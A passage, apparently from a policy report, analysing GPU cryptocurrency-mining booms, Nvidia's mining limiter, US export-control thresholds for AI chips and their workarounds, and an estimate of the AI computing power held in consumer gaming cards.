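The Radeon cost $450 and the Antminer $2,100, so the Antminer was about 4,300 times as fast per dollar. Part of that gain came from a newer manufacturing process, but most came from removing everything a programmable chip does besides the calculation. In a mining chip, each operation is a handful of transistors permanently wired to the next step. *EIP 1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, estimates the potential gain from a specialized chip at about 1,000-fold for SHA-256.

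Mining chips succeeded where neural chips had failed because their speed advantage was large enough to last. A 1,000-fold lead over chips that double in speed every 18 months lasts 15 years, three times as long as a tenfold one. Bitcoin's calculation also stays the same, so a new algorithm could not make a finished chip useless. Designers could even use old, cheap factories. The first mining chip used a 130-nanometer process when Intel was already selling 22-nanometer processors. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, paid about $500,000 for the masks of its first chip. It took more than half that sum in orders on the first day because it promised buyers 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs.

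### How Ethereum kept its miners on graphics cards

The designers of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency launched in 2015, wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary computers. Their algorithm, Ethash, makes each guess depend on memory. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* specifies a dataset of about 1 gigabyte that grows by about 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks. Each guess works as follows:

1. The miner hashes the block's data with a trial number to get a starting value.
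2. That value selects a place in the dataset, and the miner reads 128 bytes from it.
3. The miner mixes those bytes into the value, which then selects the next place.
4. After 64 reads, the miner hashes the final value and compares it with the target.

A guess therefore takes 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes of reading, and the fastest possible rate is

hashes per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

An RTX 3080 gaming card reads 760 billion bytes per second from memory, enough for 93 million Ethereum hashes per second. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) lists 98 million, which miners could reach by running the memory above its rated speed. The RTX 3070 can do about a quarter more arithmetic than the RTX 3060 Ti, but both have the same memory bandwidth and mined at almost the same rate, 62 and 60 million hashes per second.

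A specialized chip for Ethash still needs fast memory, and *EIP 1057* estimates that it would be only about twice as efficient as a GPU. Such chips did appear, and the proposal warns that they might secure as much as 40 percent of the network. Its supporters had a reason to choose a high figure, because they wanted to replace Ethash with an algorithm that suited GPUs better. Ethereum never adopted the replacement, and mining with GPUs stayed profitable.

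Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum mining closely resembles neural-network training. Bitcoin mining needs no multiplication and almost no memory. Ethereum mining needs memory bandwidth but little arithmetic, while training needs both, along with fast links between chips. Taylor describes a standard home-made Bitcoin rig with five GPUs hanging above a cheap motherboard on extender cables. The slow connection did not matter because the cards worked separately and only had to send back a rare successful hash. In training, the same cards would have spent much of their time waiting for one another's gradients. Miners also did not need error correction, since a wrong hash wastes only one guess.

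### Two booms

The price of ether, Ethereum's coin, rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. *Jon Peddie Research adds cryptomining to its data* reports that miners bought more than three million graphics cards in 2017 for $776 million, or about $260 each, and that AMD gained the most. Card sales still fell 4.6 percent in the last quarter of that year. Jon Peddie Research blamed miners for a sharp rise in prices that made the usual seasonal drop slightly worse, according to Computer Graphics World's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018).

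Nvidia did not know exactly how many of its gaming cards went to miners. *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers two quarters between May and October 2017, when the company's gaming revenue was 52 percent and then 25 percent higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that mining was driving much of the demand for gaming cards, and internal estimates agreed. Nvidia told investors that mining had increased sales of its special mining processors but did not mention its effect on gaming cards until February 2018. The SEC found this misleading. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty in 2022 without admitting or denying the findings.

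Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, estimates that about 25 percent of the high-end and midrange graphics cards shipped in early 2021, or 700,000 cards worth $500 million, went to miners and speculators. He had to estimate this share indirectly, starting from the normal number of cards sold per PC and assuming that miners bought the excess, since they build rigs without buying new PCs. If 34 cards normally sell for every 100 PCs and the number rises to 45, the method assigns the extra 11 cards, about a quarter of the total, to miners. The method can't separate miners from speculators, and it misses gamers who mined when they weren't playing.

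The second mining boom began in 2020, during a general chip shortage. Ether rose from about $240 to a peak of $4,000 in May 2021. In February 2021, before that peak, an RTX 3090 could already earn about $15 a day by mining. For *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, Wilson (2022) collected prices for unused Nvidia cards on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021.

| Card | Launch price | Average resale price | Resale price per million hashes per second |
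|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | $17.05 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | $17.85 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | $16.97 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | $19.05 |

The RTX 3080 and RTX 3060 Ti were the cheapest for their mining speed, and their prices moved with ether's. When ether rose by 1 percent in a day, the prices of these cards rose by about 0.2 percent on average. The prices of the other two cards had no significant link to ether, which fits Wilson's theory that buyers with other uses were setting them. Even for the RTX 3080, ether accounted for only about 8 percent of the daily price changes, so the data show that miners influenced prices but not how much of the doubling they caused.

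### What the booms did for AI

Mining came too late to help start deep learning. According to the SEC's order, mining had no meaningful effect on demand for Nvidia's GPUs before the fiscal year that began in early 2017, more than four years after AlexNet.

Mining later contributed modestly to Nvidia's revenue. Miners spent $776 million on graphics cards in 2017, and most of it went to AMD. The full amount would have equaled 8 percent of Nvidia's $9.7 billion revenue that fiscal year. Shareholders who sued Nvidia cited a bank's higher estimate that the company took in $1.95 billion from mining over 18 months, about 12 percent of its revenue. In the second boom, Nvidia's special mining processors brought in $550 million in the fiscal year ending January 2022, about 2 percent of revenue, and miners also bought an unknown amount of gaming cards. Peddie points out that the extra money from higher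 card prices went to resellers and speculators rather than to the chip makers, so it paid for no new chip designs.

Mining revenue was also hard to plan around. After coin prices collapsed in 2018, unsold and used cards piled up, and in the quarter ending January 2019 Nvidia's gaming revenue was 45 percent lower than a year earlier. A company that had ordered more wafers for miners could be left with unsold chips. In the second boom, the extra orders went mostly to Samsung, which made Nvidia's RTX 30 gaming chips. TSMC made the A100, the data-center GPU that AI companies were buying, so mining used few of its wafers.

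Researchers who trained networks on gaming cards paid more. A $10,000 budget would have bought 14 RTX 3080s at the launch price but only 6 at the resale price. If computing power per dollar normally doubles every two years, paying 2.4 times as much is equivalent to losing two and a half years of progress for as long as the high price lasts. The RTX 3090's 24 gigabytes of memory made it especially useful for neural networks, and some of the buyers who outbid miners for it may have been researchers. Large laboratories mostly used data-center GPUs or TPUs and would have been affected little. The booms probably hurt students and small groups more than the extra revenue helped them, but nobody knows how many experiments the booms prevented.

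### Nvidia's attempt to slow mining alone

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060, the software that operates the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half without slowing games (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Miners could buy the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate line of cards without display outputs.

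Prices suggest that halving the RTX 3060's mining speed would not have been enough to deter miners. The card reads 360 billion bytes per second, so without the limit it could mine at about 44 million hashes per second. At the $17 per million hashes per second that buyers paid for the best mining cards that summer, it would have been worth about $750 to a miner without the limit and about $375 with it, still more than its launch price of $329. Smith and Cutress likewise expected mining to remain profitable as long as ether stayed above about $1,000, and did not expect the RTX 3060 to be easier to find than other cards.

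They also explained why the limit was likely to fail. The driver runs on the miner's own computer, and one modified copy would work for every RTX 3060. Laptops with the same chip had been on sale for weeks with drivers that lacked the limit. Nvidia could not slow cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the old drivers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reports Nvidia's reply that the limit was more than a driver setting, and that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another.

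Nvidia's original limit on the RTX 3060's mining speed lasted only a few weeks. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported an early claim that miners had beaten it, but they may have been mining a coin the limit did not cover. Then Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that left the limit out. The company added a stronger version to other new cards, but mining programs recovered part of the lost speed within months and nearly all of it before Ethereum mining ended.

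The CMP 90HX mined more slowly than an RTX 3080 and used more power. It reached 86 million hashes per second on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 reached 98 million on 224. Miners could also resell an RTX 3080 to gamers, who had no use for a CMP card because it had no display output. Smith and Cutress still thought the separate cards were the more promising half of Nvidia's plan, because Nvidia could control how many chips went to miners and how many to gamers. AMD did not limit mining on its gaming cards, so miners could always buy those.

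A limit on neural-network training would be harder to write than the limit on Ethash mining. Ethash was a single fixed algorithm with an unusual pattern of memory reads, and Nvidia controlled both the chip and the driver. A driver that slowed all matrix multiplication would also slow DLSS in games and many scientific programs. If the driver looked for particular training programs instead, developers could rewrite them to avoid detection, and AI companies can afford better programmers than most miners could.

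### After Ethereum stopped

Ethereum ended mining on September 15, 2022. Its network now chooses who adds the next block from among people who have pledged coins, so nobody has to guess numbers. Unlike the limiter, this change removed the reason to mine ether on any card, old or new. Other coins that GPUs could mine were worth far too little to keep all the cards in use.

Many miners sold their cards. IEEE Computer Society's *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales* had described the risk to chip makers that unprofitable cards would end up in landfill or on eBay and take sales from new ones for a quarter or two. Nvidia's gaming revenue for the quarter ending October 2022 was 51 percent below the year before, but it had already fallen by a third in the previous quarter. Used cards explain only part of the decline, because Ether's price had dropped that spring and pandemic demand was fading. The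 used cards also added to the gaming hardware in people's homes that can run neural networks.

Some miners had already turned to AI. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company called Atlantic Crypto and started renting out GPUs for other work in 2019. According to the prospectus for its 2025 share sale, its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, when the company had more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs. Most of these were data-center models bought for AI. The company's experience of buying and running GPUs in bulk carried over from mining more than its cards did.

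Bitcoin miners could not reuse their chips for AI, because a SHA-256 chip can't multiply matrices. But they had sites with land and large power connections, which AI companies needed quickly. Taylor describes how mining had moved from homes to warehouses with cheap industrial electricity, and then to data centers wherever power, land and taxes cost least. The table lists four agreements that mining companies announced by the end of 2025.

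| Mining company | Customer | Length | Power for computers | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 12 years | about 590 MW | $10.2 billion |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack, with financial backing from Google | 10 years | about 360 MW | $6.7 billion |
| Cipher Mining | Amazon Web Services | 15 years | 300 MW | $5.5 billion |
| IREN | Microsoft | 5 years | 200 MW | $9.7 billion |

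The first three are worth between $1.2 million and $1.9 million per megawatt per year. IREN's is worth $9.7 million because IREN also supplies the GPUs, while the others mainly provide buildings, power and cooling. Converting a mine takes substantial construction because mining machines can run in simple air-cooled sheds and switch off when electricity is expensive, whereas AI customers want liquid cooling, backup power and fast network connections.

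A limit on AI data centers that only restricted new grid connections would miss a cryptocurrency mine converted to AI, because the mine would already have a connection. The limit would also have to cover changes of use at existing sites.

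## Export controls and the problem of separating AI chips from the rest

Nvidia tried to slow one use of its chips by limiting Ethereum mining, and the US government has tried something similar on a much larger scale. Since October 2022 it has required licenses for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, while trying to leave the trade in phones, ordinary servers and gaming cards alone. To do this, officials had to define numerically what separates an AI chip from other chips, which makes their rules the main real-world test of whether one use of chips can be slowed without slowing the others.

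Export controls can show how well a government tells AI chips from other chips, but they show much less about what a worldwide limit on AI computing would do, because they redirect chips without reducing the number that factories make. In a filing about a stricter version of the rules, Nvidia (2023) told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was strong.

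The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, officially aimed to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, which was a narrower goal than slowing AI. BIS argued that China's merging of civilian and military research made it hard to identify purely civilian buyers, so it sorted chips mainly by performance.

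### The 2022 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two thresholds, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both:

- Arithmetic speed: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800.
- Chip-to-chip speed: the chip's connections to other chips, counting both directions and leaving out working memory, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second.

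A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so the score stays about the same whichever format the maker advertises. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Speed that a chip gains by skipping zeros doesn't count.

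Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, was just over both thresholds. It scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links and expansion slot together carried 664 gigabytes per second. BIS expected the chip thresholds to lead to about 1,600 license applications a year and said it would review most of them with a presumption of denial. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology or software, including GPUs made by TSMC in Taiwan.

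The chip-to-chip threshold kept gaming cards outside the controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale a few days after the rule came out, with an arithmetic score of about 5,300, higher than the A100's. But it could connect to other chips only through the PC's expansion slot, at 64 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the limit. Games don't need fast links between chips, so the threshold reflected a real technical difference between gaming cards and AI chips.

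The export limit on link speed was easy to get under. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) describes how Nvidia slightly altered its two main AI chips and renamed them for Chinese customers. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed on the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use.

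### Supercomputers as an end use

Another part of the 2022 rule restricts equipment by its end use. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the volume is about that of a hall 20 meters square with a 3-meter ceiling.) A seller who knows that a chip or computer will go into such a machine in China needs a license, even if the item is far below the chip thresholds.

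About 3,000 H100s, at 67 trillion FP32 operations per second each, would make a supercomputer under this definition, as would about 2,400 RTX 4090s at 82.6 trillion each. The rule therefore treats a large AI cluster, a weather-simulation machine and a room with enough gaming cards alike. It does not cover distant computers that work together over the internet. A builder could also stay below the threshold by spreading the same chips over more space, though this would require longer cables.

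The rule depends on what the seller knows. One company told BIS that a Chinese computer could be below the threshold at delivery and exceed it later, when its owner added parts from elsewhere. The bureau answered that exporters must consider the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect a signed statement from every computer user in China. It predicted only five applications a year under this provision.

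### The 2023 revision

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips below the 2022 thresholds could train AI models almost as well as those above them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the threshold for data transfer speed between chips. Nvidia had designed its chips for China to stay under that threshold, according to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the measure, but the new thresholds leave it out and BIS confirmed the removal in its press summary.

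The 2023 rule uses two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) tidies up the earlier arithmetic score:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per operation

The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-add counts as two operations. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule never properly defined an "operation". Counting only multiply-adds settled that complaint and tied the measure closely to the arithmetic of neural networks.

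The other number is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

Without the performance density threshold, a buyer could get around the limit on a single chip's total processing performance (TPP) by buying more of a smaller model. Two chips with a TPP of 2,400, for example, together reach the limit of 4,800. The density threshold catches small chips that are fast for their size. A maker can still get under it with a large, slow chip, but then pays for far more silicon per unit of computing.

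The rule also distinguishes chips designed or marketed for data centers from all others. For sales to China, the combinations work out as follows.

| TPP and performance density | Data-center chip | Other chip, such as a gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License, normally refused | License, or advance notice to BIS |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License, normally refused | No license |
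| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice | No license |
| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice | No license |
| Anything lower | No license | No license |

To give advance notice, the seller sends BIS the details of a first shipment and waits 25 days for the agency to clear or refuse the sale. Sellers cannot use this route for military buyers.

Without the exemption for other chips, the RTX 4070, a midrange gaming card with a TPP of about 1,870 and a performance density of 6.3, would have needed a license, as would every faster card in its generation. Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro console, released a year later, can do 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 2,400. Its chip is small enough that its performance density also exceeds the limit.

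### Was the RTX 4090 banned?

The RTX 4090 was the one gaming card of its generation above 4,800. It has 512 tensor cores, each of which does 128 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers in a clock cycle, at 2.52 billion cycles per second. Its TPP is therefore

2 × (512 × 128 × 2.52 billion) = 330.3 trillion operations per second

330.3 × 16 = 5,285

The 8-bit calculation, 660.6 × 8, gives the same result. The ordinary units that shade pixels reach only 82.6 × 32 = 2,643, so the card's AI hardware puts it over the limit.

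Press accounts disagreed about whether exports of the RTX 4090 were banned. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* described a ban, while Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* called the card's status unclear. The rule and Nvidia's filings settle most of the question. On October 17, 2023, Nvidia listed the RTX 4090 among the products that would need a license. A week later, the government put the rule into effect immediately for data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), Nvidia listed those products as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, and did not include the RTX 4090.

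The restrictions on the gaming card took effect with the rest of the rule on November 17. Companies could still sell it to China, but only with a license or after BIS had cleared an advance notice. In practice, Nvidia replaced the card in China with a slower one.

Export rules can treat cards with the same chip design differently depending on how they are marketed. The L40S is a server card with the same chip design as the RTX 4090, a TPP of about 5,860 and no fast links. BIS normally refuses a license for the L40S but lets a seller of the RTX 4090 notify it instead of applying for a license. Nvidia had already separated gaming from data center use in its own contracts. The license for its GeForce gaming drivers forbids their use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency mining.

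### Chips cut to fit

The replacement, the RTX 4090 D, came out at the end of 2023 with 456 working tensor cores instead of 512:

2 × (456 × 128 × 2.52 billion) = 294.2 trillion operations per second

294.2 × 16 = 4,707

That is 2 percent below the limit. If the card had been a data-center product, the rule would still have covered it because of its density, 7.7. The next table gives scores calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

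| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links and slot, GB/s | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 664 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 464 | Free | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 1,028 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 528 | Free | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 1,028 | Free | Free |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | Free | License or notice |
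| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 64 | Free | Free |

The H20 was Nvidia's data-center chip for China after the 2023 revision. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so Nvidia did not even have to give advance notice of exports. The chip is as large as an H100 but has so much less arithmetic capacity that matching one H100's TPP takes 6.7 H20s.

The H20 kept high memory bandwidth and full-speed links, which the thresholds did not measure. It reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35 trillion. Memory bandwidth often limits a trained language model more than arithmetic does, so the H20 could be better at running one than the chip it replaced.

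In April 2025, the US government began requiring an export license for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. Press reports put the new memory bandwidth limit at 1.4 trillion bytes per second, which also affected gaming cards. Nvidia was selling Chinese gamers the RTX 5090 D, an RTX 5090 with its matrix arithmetic cut by 29 percent, which gave it a total processing performance of about 4,750. Its memory ran at 1.8 trillion bytes per second, above the reported limit. The RTX 5090 D V2, which followed in August 2025, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1.34 trillion bytes per second.

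The US then loosened its controls. In the summer of 2025, the government agreed to license the H20 again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes per second.

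By then, China was restricting purchases itself. Its regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20. In May 2026, Beijing was still refusing to let its AI companies buy the H200 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The article also relays a Financial Times report, based on a document and two people with knowledge of the matter, that Chinese customs had added the RTX 5090 D V2 to a list of banned goods on May 15.

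China's reported ban on the RTX 5090 D v2 gaming card is disputed. The Chinese card maker Colorful said the ban never happened (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful was launching a new model of the card, so it had an interest in reassuring buyers, but it was also well placed to know whether it could get the chips. The launch does not disprove the report, because a customs ban would not by itself remove cards already in China from the shops.

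### The harm to everyone else

Chinese gamers lost little speed to the export controls. The RTX 4090 D has 11 percent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, and in early reviews it rendered about 5 percent fewer frames per second. The RTX 5090 D kept all the shading hardware of the RTX 5090. Nvidia launched the 4090 D in China at 12,999 yuan, the same launch price as the 4090.

The weeks after the 2023 announcement were harder on gamers. Chinese online shops listed the RTX 4090 far above its launch price, some at more than double. Cards may not have sold at those prices, and AI companies were buying them too, so the listings don't show how much of the increase gamers paid or how much the rule caused. The rule directly affected only the top model, whereas the mining booms raised the prices of almost all cards.

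Scientists lost more, and some of that loss was deliberate. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on its blacklist, including seven national supercomputing centers and four universities. It believed that two supercomputers, the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, had been used for nuclear-weapons work. The rule is meant to hinder weapons designers at these centers, but it also unintentionally harms the chemists and climate researchers who share the machines.

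In 2015, the US blocked further supplies of the Intel Xeon Phi processors used in TianHe-2, a Chinese scientific supercomputer. Its builders designed their own accelerator instead, and by 2018 the upgraded machine ran the Linpack test at 61 petaFLOP/s, up from 34. The cutoff delayed the upgrade but did not prevent it. The effect of the later rules is harder to judge because China has stopped submitting its fastest new machines to the public rankings.

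The chips Nvidia modified for China lost more of their speed in simulation than in AI. Server makers' specifications list the H800 at about 1 trillion operations per second in FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic many simulations need, compared with 34 trillion for the H100. This is probably because an older export rule requires a license for computers whose FP64 speed, weighted by processor type, exceeds 70 trillion operations per second. A server with eight H100s is well over that limit, and one with eight H800s is far below it. A Chinese university could therefore buy nearly all of the H100's AI speed but only about 3 percent of its FP64 speed, whereas a rule meant to spare science would have limited AI speed and left FP64 speed alone.

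An H100 performs 34 trillion FP64 operations per second, which gives a TPP of only 34 × 64 = 2,176. A chip of the same size with that FP64 speed and no extra AI hardware would have a performance density of 2.7 and need no license under the 2023 thresholds, but it would still need one if the seller knew it was going into a Chinese supercomputer.

The 2023 revision extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS feared they would pass chips on to China. BIS said it would normally approve these sales unless the customer was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers did not have to notify BIS before shipping gaming cards to these countries. In January 2025 the government published a much broader rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world, with an exception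 for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. It dropped the plan that May, before companies had to comply.

The controls also burdened exporters. Commenters warned BIS that small companies might refuse legal sales because they could not follow the rules. Nvidia said it might have to move some operations out of the affected countries. The bureau tried to limit such harm by explaining that routers, network switches and DNA sequencers did not count as computers for this purpose, even with a powerful chip inside.

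The controls on factories are the least selective part of the policy. The 2022 rule also restricted equipment and services for Chinese factories that make advanced processors and memory. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses its most advanced production lines for both Huawei's phone processors and its AI chips, so a shortage of equipment slows both. One industry association warned that China would respond by increasing its production of older chips and selling them cheaply around the world. BIS acknowledged that such spillovers were possible but said it lacked the authority to deal with them.

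### What happened to Chinese AI

The rules clearly affected what Chinese companies could buy. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the 2023 revision could cancel $5 billion of Nvidia's advanced-chip orders from China. It is much less certain how far the rules slowed Chinese AI.

The best-known counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 language model in December 2024. It reported that the final training run took about two months on 2,048 H800s. The company adapted its software to the H800's slower links and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The 2022 rule therefore left DeepSeek with less computing power for training and a good deal of extra engineering work, but it did not stop the project. DeepSeek could use the H800 only because the first version of the rule allowed its export to China.

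In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. One commenter had warned that they could rent the restricted hardware as a cloud service, and the bureau said it was still considering how to respond. Smugglers also supply some chips. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that banned Blackwell systems cost about $1.1 million in China in June 2026, twice their original price.

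If a company pays double for all its hardware, a fixed budget buys half as much computing. If price-performance doubles every two years, that sets the company back by about two years. This estimate is too high for a company that also uses rented, older or Chinese chips, and too low for one that cannot get restricted chips in large numbers at any price.

The rules may also have helped Chinese chip makers. A commenter told BIS that the rules had already significantly helped Chinese materials suppliers, and the bureau replied that it had chosen products China could not yet make. By May 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in China. Both governments contributed, since Beijing was holding back purchases of the H200 that Washington would have allowed. Nobody can say how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without the rules.

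### Can a threshold separate AI chips from the rest?

The argument that the rules are narrowly targeted is that they affected few ordinary products. A recent phone's AI processor does about 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 280, far below the limits. Among gaming cards, only Nvidia's top model in each generation has exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800, and the version for China has been nearly as good for games. Nvidia could make that version because TPP mostly measures matrix arithmetic. A card's ordinary shading units could do up to 4,800 ÷ 32 = 150 trillion FP32 operations per second before exceeding the limit, and the RTX 5090 does 105 trillion. The limit therefore leaves room for faster graphics, but less for features such as DLSS that run on the tensor cores.

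Critics can point to three years in which Nvidia redesigned its chips for China around each new limit. The chips sat 1 to 2 percent below whichever arithmetic limit applied, kept full arithmetic performance when the limit was on links between chips, or kept fast memory when the limit was on arithmetic. Each time, the government had to add or tighten a measure, and each change affected more products that were not built mainly for AI. The clearest case is the removal of the chip-to-chip threshold, which closed the H800 loophole but was also the only measure that had kept every gaming card out of the rule. BIS then had to exempt gaming cards based on how they were marketed.

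The exemption for gaming cards complicates the controls because AI developers can use these cards too. The Chinese RTX 4090 D has the same chip design as the restricted L40S, and AI developers in China have bought gaming cards for their own use. Whether a card is sold for gaming or for AI matters less to a buyer willing to pool many cards.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips improve. The RTX 4080, Nvidia's second-best gaming card of 2022, had a TPP of about 3,120, and its 2025 successor, the RTX 5080, has about 3,600. Three more increases of that size would take the second-best card past 4,800. BIS wrote the exemption to keep the new rule from gradually covering more ordinary chips, but gave the exemption the same fixed ceiling of 4,800. BIS also asked the public for better ways to define the chips that raise no concern.

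Raising the ceiling is simple in principle, but it requires a government to keep deciding which products should be allowed to become more powerful. The US has so far raised the limit faster for AI chips than for gaming cards. In early 2026 it was prepared to license the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, for Chinese companies, while the card Nvidia made for Chinese gamers was still the RTX 5090 D V2, at 4,750.

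## Gaming cards as AI hardware already in people's homes

US export rules do not cover most gaming cards, and a worldwide limit on data-center chips probably wouldn't either. Millions of these cards have the same kind of matrix units as AI accelerators, so they would be part of the limit's *floor*, the computing it would not remove. If the floor is high, the limit slows AI less than governments intend, and they must either accept that or extend the rules to cards in people's homes.

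### Adding up the cards

Nobody publishes the total speed of the world's gaming cards, but their number and average speed give a rough estimate. At the start of 2024, Nvidia claimed more than 100 million PCs with its RTX cards, all of which have tensor cores. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is 150 million cards in use, allowing for later sales, AMD's cards and discarded cards. The RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, two popular midrange cards, do about 102 and 121 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Some owners have much faster cards, so the estimate below assumes an average of 130 trillion.

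The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, which does 1,979 trillion operations per second. All the gaming cards together then come to

150 million × 130 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 10 million H100-equivalents

The total would be 5 million with 100 million cards at 100 trillion operations per second, and 20 million with 200 million cards at 200 trillion. The estimate excludes consoles, phones and PCs without a separate graphics card.

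Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI accelerators by the end of 2025, and assumes that about 16 million were in operation. According to its *AI chips*, total capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total sales would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026, so gaming cards hold about a quarter as much computing power as data centers, with a range of an eighth to a half.

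Gaming cards used to have the larger share of computing power. Epoch AI's table of chip sales adds up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023. Nvidia's 100 million RTX PCs, at 100 trillion operations per second each, would have had about three times as much. Data centers have since grown much faster than the gaming market. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of the estimate for all gaming cards.

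Gaming cards still outnumber data-center chips. A July 2026 New York Times article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in data centers at about 20 million. If the combined computing power of those chips equals that of 40 million H100s, the average one is about 30 times as fast as the average gaming card.

### Why the total overstates what AI could use

Most gaming cards have too little memory to train large models. Many have only 8 to 12 gigabytes. Training typically stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 gigabytes, the entire memory of 144 cards with 8 gigabytes each.

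Home connections are also very slow compared with data-center links. Suppose a computer has to send 10 gigabytes, the gradients of a network with 2.5 billion weights. That is 80,000 megabits, so the transfer takes

- over a home connection at 100 megabits per second: 80,000 ÷ 100 = 800 seconds
- over a data-center network at 400 gigabits per second: 80 ÷ 400 = 0.2 seconds
- over the links between B200s in one server, at 900 gigabytes per second: 10 ÷ 900 = 0.01 seconds

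In a training run with 60,000 steps and one such transfer per step, the transfers alone would take 18 months. Many home connections upload more slowly than they download, which would make the transfers take longer.

Owners use their PCs for other things and switch them off at night. A card running all day at 170 watts adds about 4 kilowatt-hours to its owner's daily electricity use. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, attracted a few hundred thousand GPUs at its peak in 2020, when the pandemic gave people an unusually good reason to help. That was less than 1 percent of 150 million GPUs.

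The next table applies these limits one after another. Its percentages are illustrative guesses, except for the last, which is the efficiency Pluralis Research measured in a run over the internet, compared with a cluster of H100s. Pluralis trains models on other people's hardware.

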